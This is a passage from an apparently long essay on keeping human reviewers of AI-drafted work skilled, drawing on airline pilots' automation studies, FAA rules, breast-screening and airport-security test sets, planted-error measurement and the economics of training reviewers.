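Casner and colleagues never tested these pilots before they took up automation, so the results don't prove that the pilots lost skill. But all 16 said they had trained thoroughly in beacon navigation, so they had probably once been better at it. The researchers also warn that their reassuring result for hand skills assumes thorough early training. It may not hold for pilots who get less early training, or for junior doctors who have always had drafting software.

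*Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reported the results to the industry, but they only partly support its title. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off, but only two also switched off the flight director. Recent practice made no detectable difference to hand flying during the arrival or approach, though with so few pilots the test could easily have missed a difference. None of the pilots practised beacon navigation, so they could not be compared with pilots who did.

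Seven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training. They did no better than the other nine in any of the three instrument failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures.

Performance was more closely related to pilots' attention while the automation was on. Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else. Their thoughts were elsewhere 20% of the time on autopilot, 12% when they steered with the flight director and 7% when they flew from the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56), although with 16 pilots the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Mind wandering had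 no detectable connection with errors in hand flying.

Casner and colleagues think some pilots may have lost skill because they stopped following the flight when the computer navigates. If so, supervisors could keep their skill by doing the work alongside the machine. Airlines already expect crews to do some of this. When the computer calculates a new point to start descending, the crew is supposed to check it with a rough calculation of its own, much as the engineer predicted the cause of the payment failure. But some pilots may have made mistakes only because their minds wandered that day, whatever their habits over the years. Casner and colleagues also doubt that training can keep people attentive to a system that seldom fails.

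### What American airlines must do

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, requires some practice without automation and recommends more. In January 2013, it responded to a rise in manual handling errors with a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*. The alert encouraged but did not require airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when the workload was low, as well as in training.

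The FAA published a binding rule that November, but gave airlines until 2019 to comply. According to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, pilots must practise certain manoeuvres in an advanced simulator and repeat the training every 24 months. These include flying an instrument departure and arrival by hand, coping with unreliable airspeed readings, and recovering from a bounced landing. The rule does not require hand-flying on ordinary flights, though other rules entail some. For example, pilots generally can't engage the autopilot below 500 feet after take-off.

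Auditors from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General visited nine randomly chosen airlines to check what effect the voluntary part had had. They reported in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) that the FAA had not determined whether its alert had led to more manual flying. FAA officials estimated that automation was in use 90% of the time, but nobody had industry-wide data, and only two of the nine airlines had analysed how much their own pilots used the autopilot.

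Two airlines discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of them told pilots to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments, which resembles the FAA's advice, but its managers admitted that their pilots rarely flew in such conditions. Formal checks added little manual practice. A pilot who conducted them for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots switched on the autopilot as soon as they could, to reduce the chance of making a mistake while being graded.

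The FAA has since made its advice more specific. A second safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), recommends that pilots periodically fly entire departures and arrivals by hand, and lets the captain decide when conditions are suitable. *Flightpath Management* (2022), an FAA circular that airlines also don't have to follow, repeats this advice. It adds that familiar, repetitive test exercises may not reveal a pilot's real skill, and that a fair test covers the whole task. A pilot who flies only the last few miles by hand, with the aircraft already set up to land, hasn't shown that she can plan the descent, manage her speed and deal with a change of instructions.

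### Whether the practice works

In both the 2017 alert and the 2022 circular, the FAA warns airlines against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It therefore recommends practice but cannot say how much is enough. The FAA drew up a survey to ask 324 respondents what operators had done in response to the 2017 alert. Their answers could show whether airlines had changed their policies, but not whether the changes improved pilots' flying.

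The auditors' report describes a 2010 study that casts doubt on the effect of practice. The Flight Safety Foundation, an industry body, published tests of 30 experienced airline pilots who flew basic manoeuvres without the usual aids. Although 80% of the pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, their average scores ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, below the FAA's standard of 4. Casner and colleagues got a better result for hand flying. The pilots in the 2010 study may have flown by hand less than they said, or they may have practised mostly with a flight director's on-screen guidance, which Casner and colleagues think is probably not enough to keep instrument scanning sharp.

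The best evidence that practice preserves skills is indirect. Skills that pilots exercised in some form held up better than navigation without the computer, which they never exercised. But hand skills also held up after four months of complete inactivity in 1971, so they may be harder to forget. To find out whether practice works, researchers would need to randomly assign pilots to different amounts of it and later test them on problems they hadn't rehearsed. Airlines may be right to require practice without such a trial, since an accident could kill hundreds of people, but aviation's long experience does not prove that practice works.

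### A practice schedule for a doctor

A hospital that wanted to copy the airlines would lack their approved simulators and regular checks. It would also have no instrument to show that a diagnosis is missing from a discharge summary, as a pilot's instruments show an error of 300 feet. But it has thousands of old charts that its doctors could practise on without endangering anyone, and it often knows what later happened to those patients.

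So far, AI-free practice in the drafting professions seems to be mostly a proposal or a personal habit. For example, Raka and colleagues propose it for trainee doctors, and the Anthropic engineer occasionally works without Claude. Nobody has tested whether either helps.

The schedule below is therefore an inference from the evidence on pilots and reviewers. No trial supports it as a whole, and the frequencies in particular are guesses.

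| What the doctor does, with the software off | How often | Standard | Assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the diagnoses, medicines and follow-up from a past patient's chart | Monthly | A list that two senior doctors agreed on beforehand | One of those two doctors |
| Writes a whole summary from a past patient's chart | Every three months | The same kind of list, plus whether the most urgent point comes first | A senior doctor who doesn't know who wrote it |
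| Reviews 40 past drafts, half of them flawed | Every six months | Catch rate and false-alarm rate | Someone who knows where the flaws are |

If doctors resemble pilots, the monthly exercise is the most important, because it practises deciding what belongs in the summary. Casner's pilots could still tune a beacon but lost track of the flight. Similarly, a doctor will probably lose the habit of asking whether a patient should still be taking a blood thinner before she forgets how to write a sentence about it. She should also start from the full chart. If the software picks out the relevant facts first, she is like a pilot who flies by hand but follows the flight director. Writing a complete summary takes longer and may add little, but it is the only one of the three exercises that would show whether she could still do the job if the software failed.

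The intervals come from aviation. In 1971, four months without flying weakened pilots' mental skills, and American pilots may not fly under instrument rules after six months of inactivity. The doctor still examines patients and prescribes for them, so she may need less practice than pilots do. The FAA's warning about quotas applies here too, but a hospital could collect the evidence that the FAA lacks. It could randomly assign half its doctors to the monthly exercise and test how well both groups review flawed drafts, once before the exercise begins and again a year later.

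Leaving the timing to the doctor would probably fail, because people who may practise only when things are quiet may never get the chance. This happened at the airline that allowed manual flying only in low-threat environments. The FAA has good reasons to let a captain decide when to fly by hand, because she has passengers on board and the weather may be bad. Practising on old charts carries no such risk, so the hospital can put the session in the rota. If it also wants doctors to practise on current patients, it could hide the software's draft until the doctor has finished her own and can compare the two.

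For the first two exercises, the assessors need to set the standard before they read anyone's work, and it should cover only substance. The Dartmouth research suggests that comparing a doctor's wording with a colleague's would mostly measure style. The assessors could instead count important omissions and errors, and treat some of them, such as continuing a medicine that the ward had stopped, as an automatic fail.

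Neither writing exercise measures how well the doctor judges someone else's draft, so the schedule includes a third exercise. The flaws should vary from one session to the next and include kinds she hasn't met in training. The auditors cite a 2013 NASA experiment suggesting that what pilots learn from predictable, scripted emergencies may not carry over to real ones. For each draft she flags, the doctor should also point to the line in the chart that proves her right. Otherwise she could get credit for a vague suspicion, like that of the pilots who said something was wrong but followed the faulty instrument anyway.

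A single session gives little information about one doctor's skill. If her true catch rate is 80%, she will catch between 13 and 19 of the 20 flawed drafts about 95% of the time, so a drop from 17 to 14 could easily be luck. If 20 doctors each reviewed different drafts, their average would be accurate to within about four percentage points. The hospital could therefore detect a large decline across a department long before it could fairly tell one doctor that she was getting worse.

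The doctor shouldn't grade herself, since the Flight Safety Foundation's pilots overestimated their own skill. Someone also has to make sure the software stays off, because some people in the trial runs of the Trio experiment used AI after being told not to, and a doctor under assessment has even more reason to. The assessors also need to be able to do the task themselves, as the FAA recommends for flight instructors. Senior doctors who learned to write summaries before the software arrived can do this now, but they may have stopped writing them too. The hospital should schedule them first, while some of them can still agree on what a good summary contains without looking at a draft.

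## Breast screening and airport security: libraries of known cases

Before a hospital can test a doctor on 40 past drafts, somebody has to establish which are flawed. Breast screening and airport security have had to solve this problem because their staff search images for cancers and weapons that are nearly always absent, and seldom learn what they missed. Both now test staff on cases with known answers. Searching images is different from reviewing drafts, so their experience applies only by analogy.

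Breast-screening readers look at mammograms and decide which women to call back for further tests. In rich countries, about 8 to 15 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer, according to *Look how far we have come*, a review of training for readers. A reader who misses a cancer on a mammogram may not find out until the woman's next screening, one to three years later. So an audit of real results can take several years to collect enough cases to classify a reader's performance.

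### Sixty mammograms at a time

Every breast-screening reader in the UK has to take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that issues two test sets a year. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes how the organisers and a panel of radiologists with more than 20 years' screening experience choose 60 difficult cases for each set from mammograms contributed by British screening centres. Each set includes many more cancers than a reader normally sees. Readers examine the images at their own centres and record on a website what they found and where.

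The panel draws on its experience to choose instructive cases, but a biopsy proves that a case is cancer. The organisers use the pathology report to mark where the cancer is, and these marks also need checking. In 2023 another expert checked the marks for all 328 cancers in the sets used for that research against the biopsy locations.

Australia has a similar scheme called BREAST, which began in 2011. According to *Radiologist Self-training*, the scheme issues new sets of 60 cases each year. A reader takes about two hours to mark the cancers in a set and then gets a summary of how well she found cancers and recognised normal cases.

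Proving that a mammogram is normal is harder, because doctors don't biopsy women who seem healthy. *Surgical and Radiology Trainees’ Proficiency in Reading Mammograms* describes a shorter BREAST set, in which at least two senior radiologists had agreed that each normal case was normal over two rounds of screening. A cancer that everyone overlooked in the first round would have had time to grow by the second. Six of the 20 cases were cancers. At the usual rate, a reader would have to examine mammograms from between 400 and 750 women to find six.

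Test sets can also target a particular weakness. British readers had been calling back too many healthy women, so in October 2021 PERFORMS offered an extra set about features that do not need further investigation. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Can a specificity-focused PERFORMS case set affect the performance of breast screening readers?*, compared 317 readers' results in the ordinary rounds before and after the extra set. The readers called back significantly fewer women afterwards, which is encouraging, but the set was optional and the later round may have contained easier cases. Fewer recalls are also an improvement only if readers don't start missing cancers.

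### How well the scores predict real work

PERFORMS scores distinguish beginners from experienced readers. In Chen (2016), *How new readers perform as compared to more experienced readers*, 59 new readers detected 72% of the cancers in a set, and 726 experienced readers detected 86%. The paper says the new readers were also worse at recognising normal cases, but its figures show them doing slightly better (86% against 84%). If the figures are right, the new readers were more reluctant to call anyone back, so part of the gap in cancer detection may reflect caution instead of skill.

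For a hospital, it matters more whether a test can identify the weaker readers among its experienced staff. In *Can real-life screening performance be predicted by an individual’s PERFORMS data?*, Chen, James and colleagues (2019) compared the PERFORMS scores of 447 readers with three years of their real screening results. They sorted the readers into four groups by how many cancers they found and how many women they called back. Readers who did poorly on both had significantly lower PERFORMS scores than readers who found many cancers. But the published statistics imply that the grouping accounts for only about 4% of the variation in scores.

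The true relationship is probably stronger than that, because three years of real results are an unreliable measure of a reader, and sorting people into four groups discards information. *The relationship between breast screening readers’ real-life performance and their associated performance* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2018) reports that an earlier regional study found a strong correlation between PERFORMS and real cancer detection. Still, a hospital could reasonably use a score like this to decide whom to offer more training, but not to decide whose work is unsafe.

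There is less evidence that taking the tests makes readers better. *Radiologist Self-training* cites research in which regular annual practice with BREAST improved performance by up to 30%. That figure is the best result, and people who take the same kind of test every year also get used to it. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers and found a correlation of 0.69 between their sensitivity on a test set and the later change in their real cancer detection. This suggests that a good score predicts improvement, but without a randomised comparison it doesn't show that the test caused the improvement.

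### Why people miss rare things

Another weakness of a test set full of cancers is that people search differently when there is more to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 people to look for tools among pictures of other objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. They had got used to answering "no" and had begun to give up in less time than it normally took to find a tool.

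Wolfe later used X-rays of luggage. According to his explanation in WBUR (2011), a typical participant misses about four of 20 bags containing guns or knives when they are in a stack of 40 bags, and eight or nine when the same 20 are in a stack of 1,000.

In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff offered a less worrying explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They repeated the tool search with 20 people and let half of them press a key to reverse their last answer. Those who couldn't correct themselves missed 10% of common tools and 31% of rare ones. Those who could missed 4% of common tools and 10% of rare ones, and that gap may be due to chance. Many people had evidently seen the rare tool but pressed "no" out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that radiologists would make this mistake, since they spend at least half a minute on an X-ray, while the participants spent less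 than three seconds on a picture.

Later results for mammograms suggest that even experts working more slowly miss rare targets. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe report that readers missed 30% of a group of cancers in the clinic, where cancer was rare, but 12% of the same cancers when cancers were common. The researchers caution in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that they specially selected the cases, so the 30% isn't the hospital's real miss rate. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested 125 newly trained airport screeners and found that they also miss rare targets (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, 2013).

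People mostly don't get worse at telling a gun from a hairdryer when guns are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's ability to distinguish them from other items did not change reliably, but they wanted much more evidence before saying that one was there. This shift tended to be larger in smaller experiments, so the published average may be too high, but its direction was consistent. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

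Psychologists separate these two things with a measure called *d′* ("d-prime"). If *c* is the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

$$d' = z(c) - z(f)$$

where *z* turns a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. The doctor who catches 80% of flawed letters and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones has a *d′* of 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12. Suppose the software improves and she becomes more reluctant to flag anything, so that her catch rate falls to 55%. If she can still tell flawed letters from sound ones as well as before, her false-alarm rate will fall too, to about 2.3%. If she catches 55% and still wrongly flags 10%, her *d′* has dropped to 1.41, and she has become worse at telling the two apart.

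A hospital that knows both rates can therefore distinguish a doctor who has lost skill from one who has only become less inclined to suspect errors. More medical training might help the first doctor, but the second needs something that makes her expect errors.

Inattention may matter too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 members of the public and attributed most misses of rare targets to people thinking about something else. The pilots who made more navigation errors also tended to be thinking about something else. This explanation is compatible with the others, since someone who expects to find nothing has little reason to pay attention.

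### Planted weapons

Telling people to be careful doesn't solve the problem. Fleck and Mitroff warned their participants not to slip into automatic "no" answers, but the participants did so anyway. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists other measures that failed, including making people wait before they answered and showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Wolfe's group tried seven remedies in 2007, and only one helped, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The researchers interrupted the search with a short burst of bags in which weapons were common, and told people after each bag whether they had been right. People then caught more weapons when they went back to searching for rare ones, though they also raised more false alarms. Caruso and colleagues report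 that bursts had the same effect on the newly trained airport screeners.

Becker and colleagues tested whether scattering the extra targets through the work was as effective as presenting them in a single burst. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Each student did two rounds of 250 ordinary searches, a tenth of which contained a T. In one round, about half of the students also got 50 scattered searches that always contained a T, and a red circle showed its location after each one. Students found more of the ordinary Ts in the round with these extra searches, and the improvement was about as large as with a single burst. Students rarely raised false alarms under either method.

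The improvement depended on what the researchers planted. In a later experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and 80% of the planted targets were of one kind. The students found 79% of the ordinary targets of that kind, up from 70.5%. For the other kind, the figure rose only from 67% to 70%, which could be chance. If a hospital planted mostly wrong medicines in AI-written drafts, its doctors would probably get better at catching wrong medicines but might improve little at noticing a missing diagnosis.

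Airports in many countries already plant targets in this way, using threat image projection (TIP), software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener spots it, the machine immediately shows that the threat was artificial. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that TIP makes threats appear more often, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise lack, and measures their performance. In the American version, a screener whose monthly results fall below a standard must take remedial training.

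Feedback on planted threats differs from feedback on every search. Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report rare targets when they learned after every search whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of this feedback confirmed that nothing was there. A hospital should therefore tell a doctor when she misses a planted error, but should not tell her she was right every time she passes a sound letter.

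Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that had adopted TIP, compared with airports that hadn't. Outsiders can't easily check how well it works now, because American performance data are secret. *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), says that some airports had failed to submit their TIP data to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. The TSA had never analysed the data it did receive for national trends, so it couldn't tell whether its screeners were improving.

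### When the drafts get better

As AI drafts improve, their reviewers will face the same problem. Suppose the doctor reviews ten discharge summaries a day. If 5% are flawed, she sees 20 flawed summaries in every 400 she reads, which takes about two months of work. If the vendor reduces the error rate to 0.5%, she has to read 4,000 to see 20, which takes more than a year and a half.

Suppose her catch rate also falls from 80% to 55%, as it did for people searching the larger stack of bags.

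| In 4,000 summaries | 5% flawed | 0.5% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed summaries | 200 | 20 |
| She catches | 160 | 11 |
| She passes | 40 | 9 |

Patients are much better off with the improved software, even though the doctor has become worse at catching its errors. She also stops far fewer errors than she used to, and has only 11 chances in a year and a half to see a real one. The 55% is a guess, because Wolfe compared rates of 50% and 2%, and few of the experiments Caruso and colleagues collected went below 1%.

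An overall error rate can also hide much rarer kinds of error. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If 0.5% of summaries are flawed, and one flawed summary in 20 includes another patient's test results, the doctor will see this mistake once in 4,000 summaries. It could easily be among the most dangerous mistakes, and she would have almost no reason to expect it.

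### Building a library of drafts

A hospital could start its library with summaries that doctors wrote before it bought the software. Some of these may be poor, so two senior doctors would read each chart and separately list what the summary should contain before reading the original summary. They could also find out what happened to the patient. The outcome is weaker evidence than a biopsy, because a patient can recover despite a bad summary, but it sometimes reveals an omission that both senior doctors missed.

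| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | The chart of a patient who went home in 2019, before the software |
| Sound version | The ward doctor's summary, which two senior doctors have corrected |
| Flawed version | The same summary, but with a blood thinner that the ward had stopped |
| Proof | The line in the drug chart that records the stop |
| Reason it matters | The patient had been bleeding, and the family doctor would have restarted the drug |
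| What happened later | The patient stayed off the drug and did not return to hospital |

In training, a junior doctor can read the two versions side by side and try to explain the difference before she sees the reason. This gives her what Sadler thought a grade leaves out. In a test, each doctor should see only one version, because a doctor who remembers the other could find the flaw without understanding it. The test also needs sound versions, to measure how often she reports a flaw that isn't there.

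If the two seniors still disagree about a summary after discussing it, the hospital shouldn't use it to grade anyone. But it should keep some of these disputed cases, because a library of only clear-cut cases would be easier than real work. The disputed cases could be the best ones for juniors and seniors to argue about.

The flawed versions should contain mistakes that the software makes. The hospital can collect these from corrections, complaints and pharmacists' calls, but those sources include only errors that someone noticed. To find the others, the seniors would need to check a random sample of new drafts against the full charts.

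They would have to repeat this whenever the vendor changes the software. Innovations Report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates* describes an experiment in which 16 people practised finding knives in X-rays of bags. They got better, but most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers changed the sizes of the knives. Practice doesn't always have to match so closely. Wolfe's bursts worked with different guns and knives from those in the main search. But the reader who recognised every AI article by Claude and almost none by o1-pro had learned a cue that went out of date without warning. The hospital should retire old errors gradually and keep some cases unchanged from year to year. Otherwise, if scores fell after an update, it couldn't tell whether the doctors had got worse or the test had got harder.

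### AI drafts among the examples

A few years after the software arrives, somebody may add recent summaries to the library because the old ones look dated. Most of the recent ones began as AI drafts. They all look like examples of good work because a doctor signed each one, but the signature shows only that a busy reviewer didn't object.

In the thousand-draft example, 3.4% of the letters the doctor passed were flawed once her catch rate had fallen to 40%. If the hospital used 200 of those letters as examples of sound work, about seven would contain an error that matters, and these would be the kinds of error that reviewers tend to miss. In a test, the assessor would mark a colleague who flagged one of these errors as raising a false alarm and give full credit to one who missed it, which would train doctors to overlook the errors they most need to notice.

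A subtler problem is that the standard for a good reply can drift. The Dartmouth researchers' models produced replies with far more diagnoses and far fewer questions than clinicians' replies. If the library fills with replies like these, a junior who learns from it will come to think that good replies seldom include questions, even if no individual reply contains a mistake.

The library can include some AI drafts. The hospital needs them to show what the software produces, and a draft that has passed a full check against the chart is genuine work. Every entry needs to record where it came from and who established that it was sound, and nobody should accept a routine signature as proof. The software can attach a permanent label when it creates a draft, whereas anyone trying to work out a draft's origin from its prose five years later would often be guessing. If another language model decided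 which examples were sound, it might overlook the same errors as the software that wrote them.

### What 16 out of 20 means

Suppose the hospital plants 20 errors in the doctor's work and she catches 16. Her catch rate on these errors is 80%, but she may have been lucky or unlucky. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples, gives

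$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share she caught, *n* is the number of planted errors, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Caught | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 5% to 70% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

In the 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, each physician who reviewed AI-drafted replies saw four planted errors. That was enough to show that the group missed most of them, but too few to say much about any one physician.

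Detecting a change takes even more planted errors. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a catch rate had fallen from 80% to 40%, the hospital would need about 23 planted errors before the fall and 23 after it. It would need about 80 each time for a fall to 60%, and about 290 for a fall to 70%. If it planted an error in one of every 100 summaries, the doctor would see 24 in a year of 2,400 summaries and would need more than four years to reach 100. A department of 20 doctors would reach 100 in about ten weeks.

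The hospital can also use planted errors to estimate how many real ones are getting through. Suppose the doctor caught 16 of the 20 planted errors and also found 40 real ones. If she catches both kinds equally often, there were about 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 real errors, and she missed ten. This estimate is very uncertain, because the interval from 58% to 92% means she could have missed anywhere from about 4 to 28. The method also fails if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, because the hospital would then underestimate how many real errors she missed.

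### Cheating, and errors that escape

Doctors may learn to recognise the planted errors, perhaps because they always arrive on a Monday or because the altered sentence doesn't quite match the software's style. A doctor who spots such signs will catch most of the planted errors, but the hospital won't know how many real errors that doctor catches. To check for this, the hospital could give colleagues who aren't taking part a mix of drafts with real and planted errors, and ask them to guess which errors are planted. If they do better than chance, the planted errors need to be made more realistic. Doctors will also tell each other about memorable cases, so the hospital should retire a case once many of them have seen it.

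Managers can have as much reason as doctors to want good results. In 2015 the TSA concluded that one of its two programmes of covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through checkpoints, had been unreliable and had probably made screeners look better than they were. GAO doesn't attribute this to cheating. The TSA hired an outside contractor to run validation tests, and a hospital could take a similar precaution by having another department plant the errors and count the results.

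Planting errors in live work carries a risk that TIP doesn't, because a missed artificial gun was never in the bag, whereas a family doctor could prescribe a planted medicine that the first doctor missed. The safest method is to invent the patient as well, so that nobody can be harmed, but doctors who know their wards would soon recognise which patients were invented. For a real patient, the software would have to hold back the flawed summary as soon as the doctor signed it, show her what she had missed, and give her the original draft to review. She would still need to check that draft carefully, because it could contain a real error. Somebody would also have to confirm every day that each planted error had been removed.

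Suppose the 20 doctors get 480 planted errors a year and miss 40% of them, or 192. If the safeguard fails once in every 1,000 misses, about one planted error will reach a family doctor every five years. The same doctors review 48,000 summaries a year, and if 0.5% contain real errors, that is 240 summaries. If planting errors raised the share of real errors the doctors catch from 60% to 65%, they would stop 12 more a year. Becker and colleagues found a gain of about that size, but their students were looking for letters of the alphabet, and one search in six contained a planted target, not one in 100. If the real gain were zero, the hospital would still be putting patients at a small risk to measure its doctors. It could get a similar measurement from past charts at no risk to anyone. It would make sense to start with past charts, and to plant errors in live work only after the safeguard had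 caught every one in a long trial with invented patients.

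## Who pays to keep reviewers skilled

Practice sessions and libraries of known cases cost money, and doctors aren't seeing patients during the sessions. Keeping reviewers skilled prevents harm, often to people outside the hospital, so whoever pays for it may not be the one who benefits.

Suppose a reviewer at an accounting firm checks 1,000 AI-drafted reports a year. Twenty contain an error that matters, and each error she misses does $5,000 of damage. If the firm spends $12,000 a year on practice for her, she catches 90% of the errors and misses two. Without practice, she catches 60% and misses eight. Practice therefore prevents $30,000 of damage a year, well above its cost. But if the firm bears only a third of the damage and its clients bear the rest, practice saves the firm only $10,000, which is less than it spends.

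| | With practice | Without practice |
|---|---|---|
| Errors missed | 2 | 8 |
| Total damage | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Firm's share of the damage | $3,333 | $13,333 |
| Cost of practice | $12,000 | $0 |
| Total cost to the firm | $15,333 | $13,333 |
| Total cost to firm and clients | $22,000 | $40,000 |

Dropping the practice saves the firm a net $2,000 a year and costs its clients $20,000. The firm would gain from paying for practice only if it bore more than 40% of the damage. Even then, it might not realise this, because its accounts show the $12,000 cost of practice but not the six misses that practice prevents. To detect that benefit, the firm would have to plant known errors and measure how many the reviewer catches.

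Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI makes work cheap to produce across the economy, people's capacity to check it becomes the scarce input. In their model, firms use AI wherever it costs less than a human worker, whether or not they can afford to have anyone check the results. A firm will spend less on checking if it bears less of the damage from mistakes.

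Catalini and his colleagues recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance. The accounting firm wouldn't have to pay for all the damage, since raising its share from a third to a half would make the practice worth paying for. But a court can make a firm pay only for damage that somebody traces to it, and the harm from a bad discharge summary may never be traced.

The model also explains how checking could become more expensive:

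$$\text{cost of checking} = \frac{\text{wage} \times \text{delay before anyone knows whether the work was right}}{\text{checker's experience}}$$

If reviewers' experience halves and nothing else changes, the cost of checking doubles and firms leave more work unchecked. People gain experience by combining education with practice, so education alone adds nothing. When AI takes over the routine work, juniors lose their practice and the profession eventually runs short of people who can check AI's work. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop.

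This conclusion depends on what counts as practice. The paper's equation for experience includes routine work and simulated practice, but not time spent checking. If people can also learn by judging work and hearing whether they were right, as chick sexers seem to, the shortage would be less severe.

### When the reviewer leaves

Suppose the firm spends the $12,000 on a course at the start of the year, and the reviewer then prevents an average of $30 of damage per report. A firm that bears all of the damage breaks even once she has reviewed 400 reports, but one that bears a third needs 1,200, which is more than a year's work. If she leaves for a rival after 250, even a firm that bears all of the damage loses money, and the rival gets a skilled reviewer without paying for the course. The course can still be worth its cost to society if she goes on catching errors at the rival, but each firm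 would prefer to hire a reviewer whom another firm has paid to train.

Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains this difficulty with the economist Gary Becker's argument that firms won't pay to teach skills that employees can take to a competitor. Employers have paid for training by giving juniors work that earns money while they learn. A law firm, for example, can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer who reviews contracts. If AI reviews the contracts instead, the firm loses the income that paid for her training.

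### Paying for training with work

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model how AI affects the bargain between a junior and the firm that trains her. As Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains, they assume the junior can't afford her training and can't credibly promise to pay later. She therefore covers the cost by producing work worth more than her wage, and the firm spreads out the training to benefit from her work for longer.

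Their main result is that AI leaves training at least as profitable as before if a fully trained person produces more than *e* (about 2.72) times as much as a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. In an earlier version, they compared the trained person's output with that of AI working alone.

A simplified version of the bargain shows where *e* comes from. Suppose the firm keeps everything a junior produces during her training, and she can leave at any time and earn what her skills are worth. To keep her, the firm has to teach her just fast enough that staying is as good as leaving, which makes her output grow at the rate of interest. If *X* is a trained person's yearly output, *r* the interest rate and *T* the years of training, the firm's profit in today's money is

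$$X\,T\,e^{-rT}$$

The firm's profit is highest when the training lasts *T* = 1/*r* years, where *r* is the interest rate, or ten years at 10% interest. The junior then starts at *X*/*e*, about 37% of a trained person's output, *X*. AI changes the training only if it can replace people who produce more than that. The firm then has to teach her enough to outperform the AI before her work is useful, which leaves less to teach her in exchange for her work, so the training gets shorter.

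| Trained person's output | Output needed to beat AI | Ratio | Years of training | Firm's profit, before hiring and teaching costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $30,000 | 3.3 | 10 | $368,000 |
| $100,000 | $50,000 | 2 | 6.9 | $347,000 |
| $100,000 | $80,000 | 1.25 | 2.2 | $179,000 |
| $150,000 | $50,000 | 3 | 10 | $552,000 |

In the third row, a firm that spends $200,000 to hire and teach each junior would stop hiring them. In the last row, AI has also made trained people more productive, and training is more profitable than ever. Garicano and Rayo therefore don't predict that apprenticeships will disappear. The outcome depends on whether AI raises the value of trained people faster than it raises the standard a beginner has to meet.

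It also depends on the assumption that juniors can't pay later. Kellogg Insight mentions contracts that would require them to work for lower pay after training, as well as public grants and loans. These could keep training going when the ratio is below *e*, though at a cost to juniors or taxpayers. But if clients bear most of the damage from missed errors, a skilled reviewer is worth less to the firm than to society, and the firm will train too few reviewers even if the bargain still works.

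### Learning from a weaker teacher

Juniors might keep their jobs and still end up less skilled. In the June 2026 version of *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) assumes that each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. In the model, there are as many novices as experts, but each expert who takes on work needs several novices, so only the best experts employ anyone.

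Suppose each working expert needs five novices, so the best fifth of experts train the whole next generation. If AI takes over one novice's share of the work, each expert needs only four, and the best quarter of experts now train novices. Every novice still has a job, but the best fifth of experts train only 80% of them. The rest learn from experts who weren't previously good enough to employ anyone. Output rises at first because more experts are working and the AI is productive. But the best methods spread more slowly, so later growth can be lower.

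Novices would pay to stay with the best experts, but they have no money and can't borrow against skills that a lender can't inspect or repossess. The most they can do is work for nothing. If they could borrow, more of them would keep those places. The loss of places could also disappear if AI saved experts enough time to take on more projects. If an expert needs four novices per project instead of five but can run a quarter more projects, the expert still trains five. Ide thinks the early evidence, which he calls preliminary, better fits the case in which places are lost.

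Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that novices become exact copies of their teachers. A junior doctor learns from several seniors and from her own patients, so losing a place with the best senior would probably hurt her training less than the model implies.

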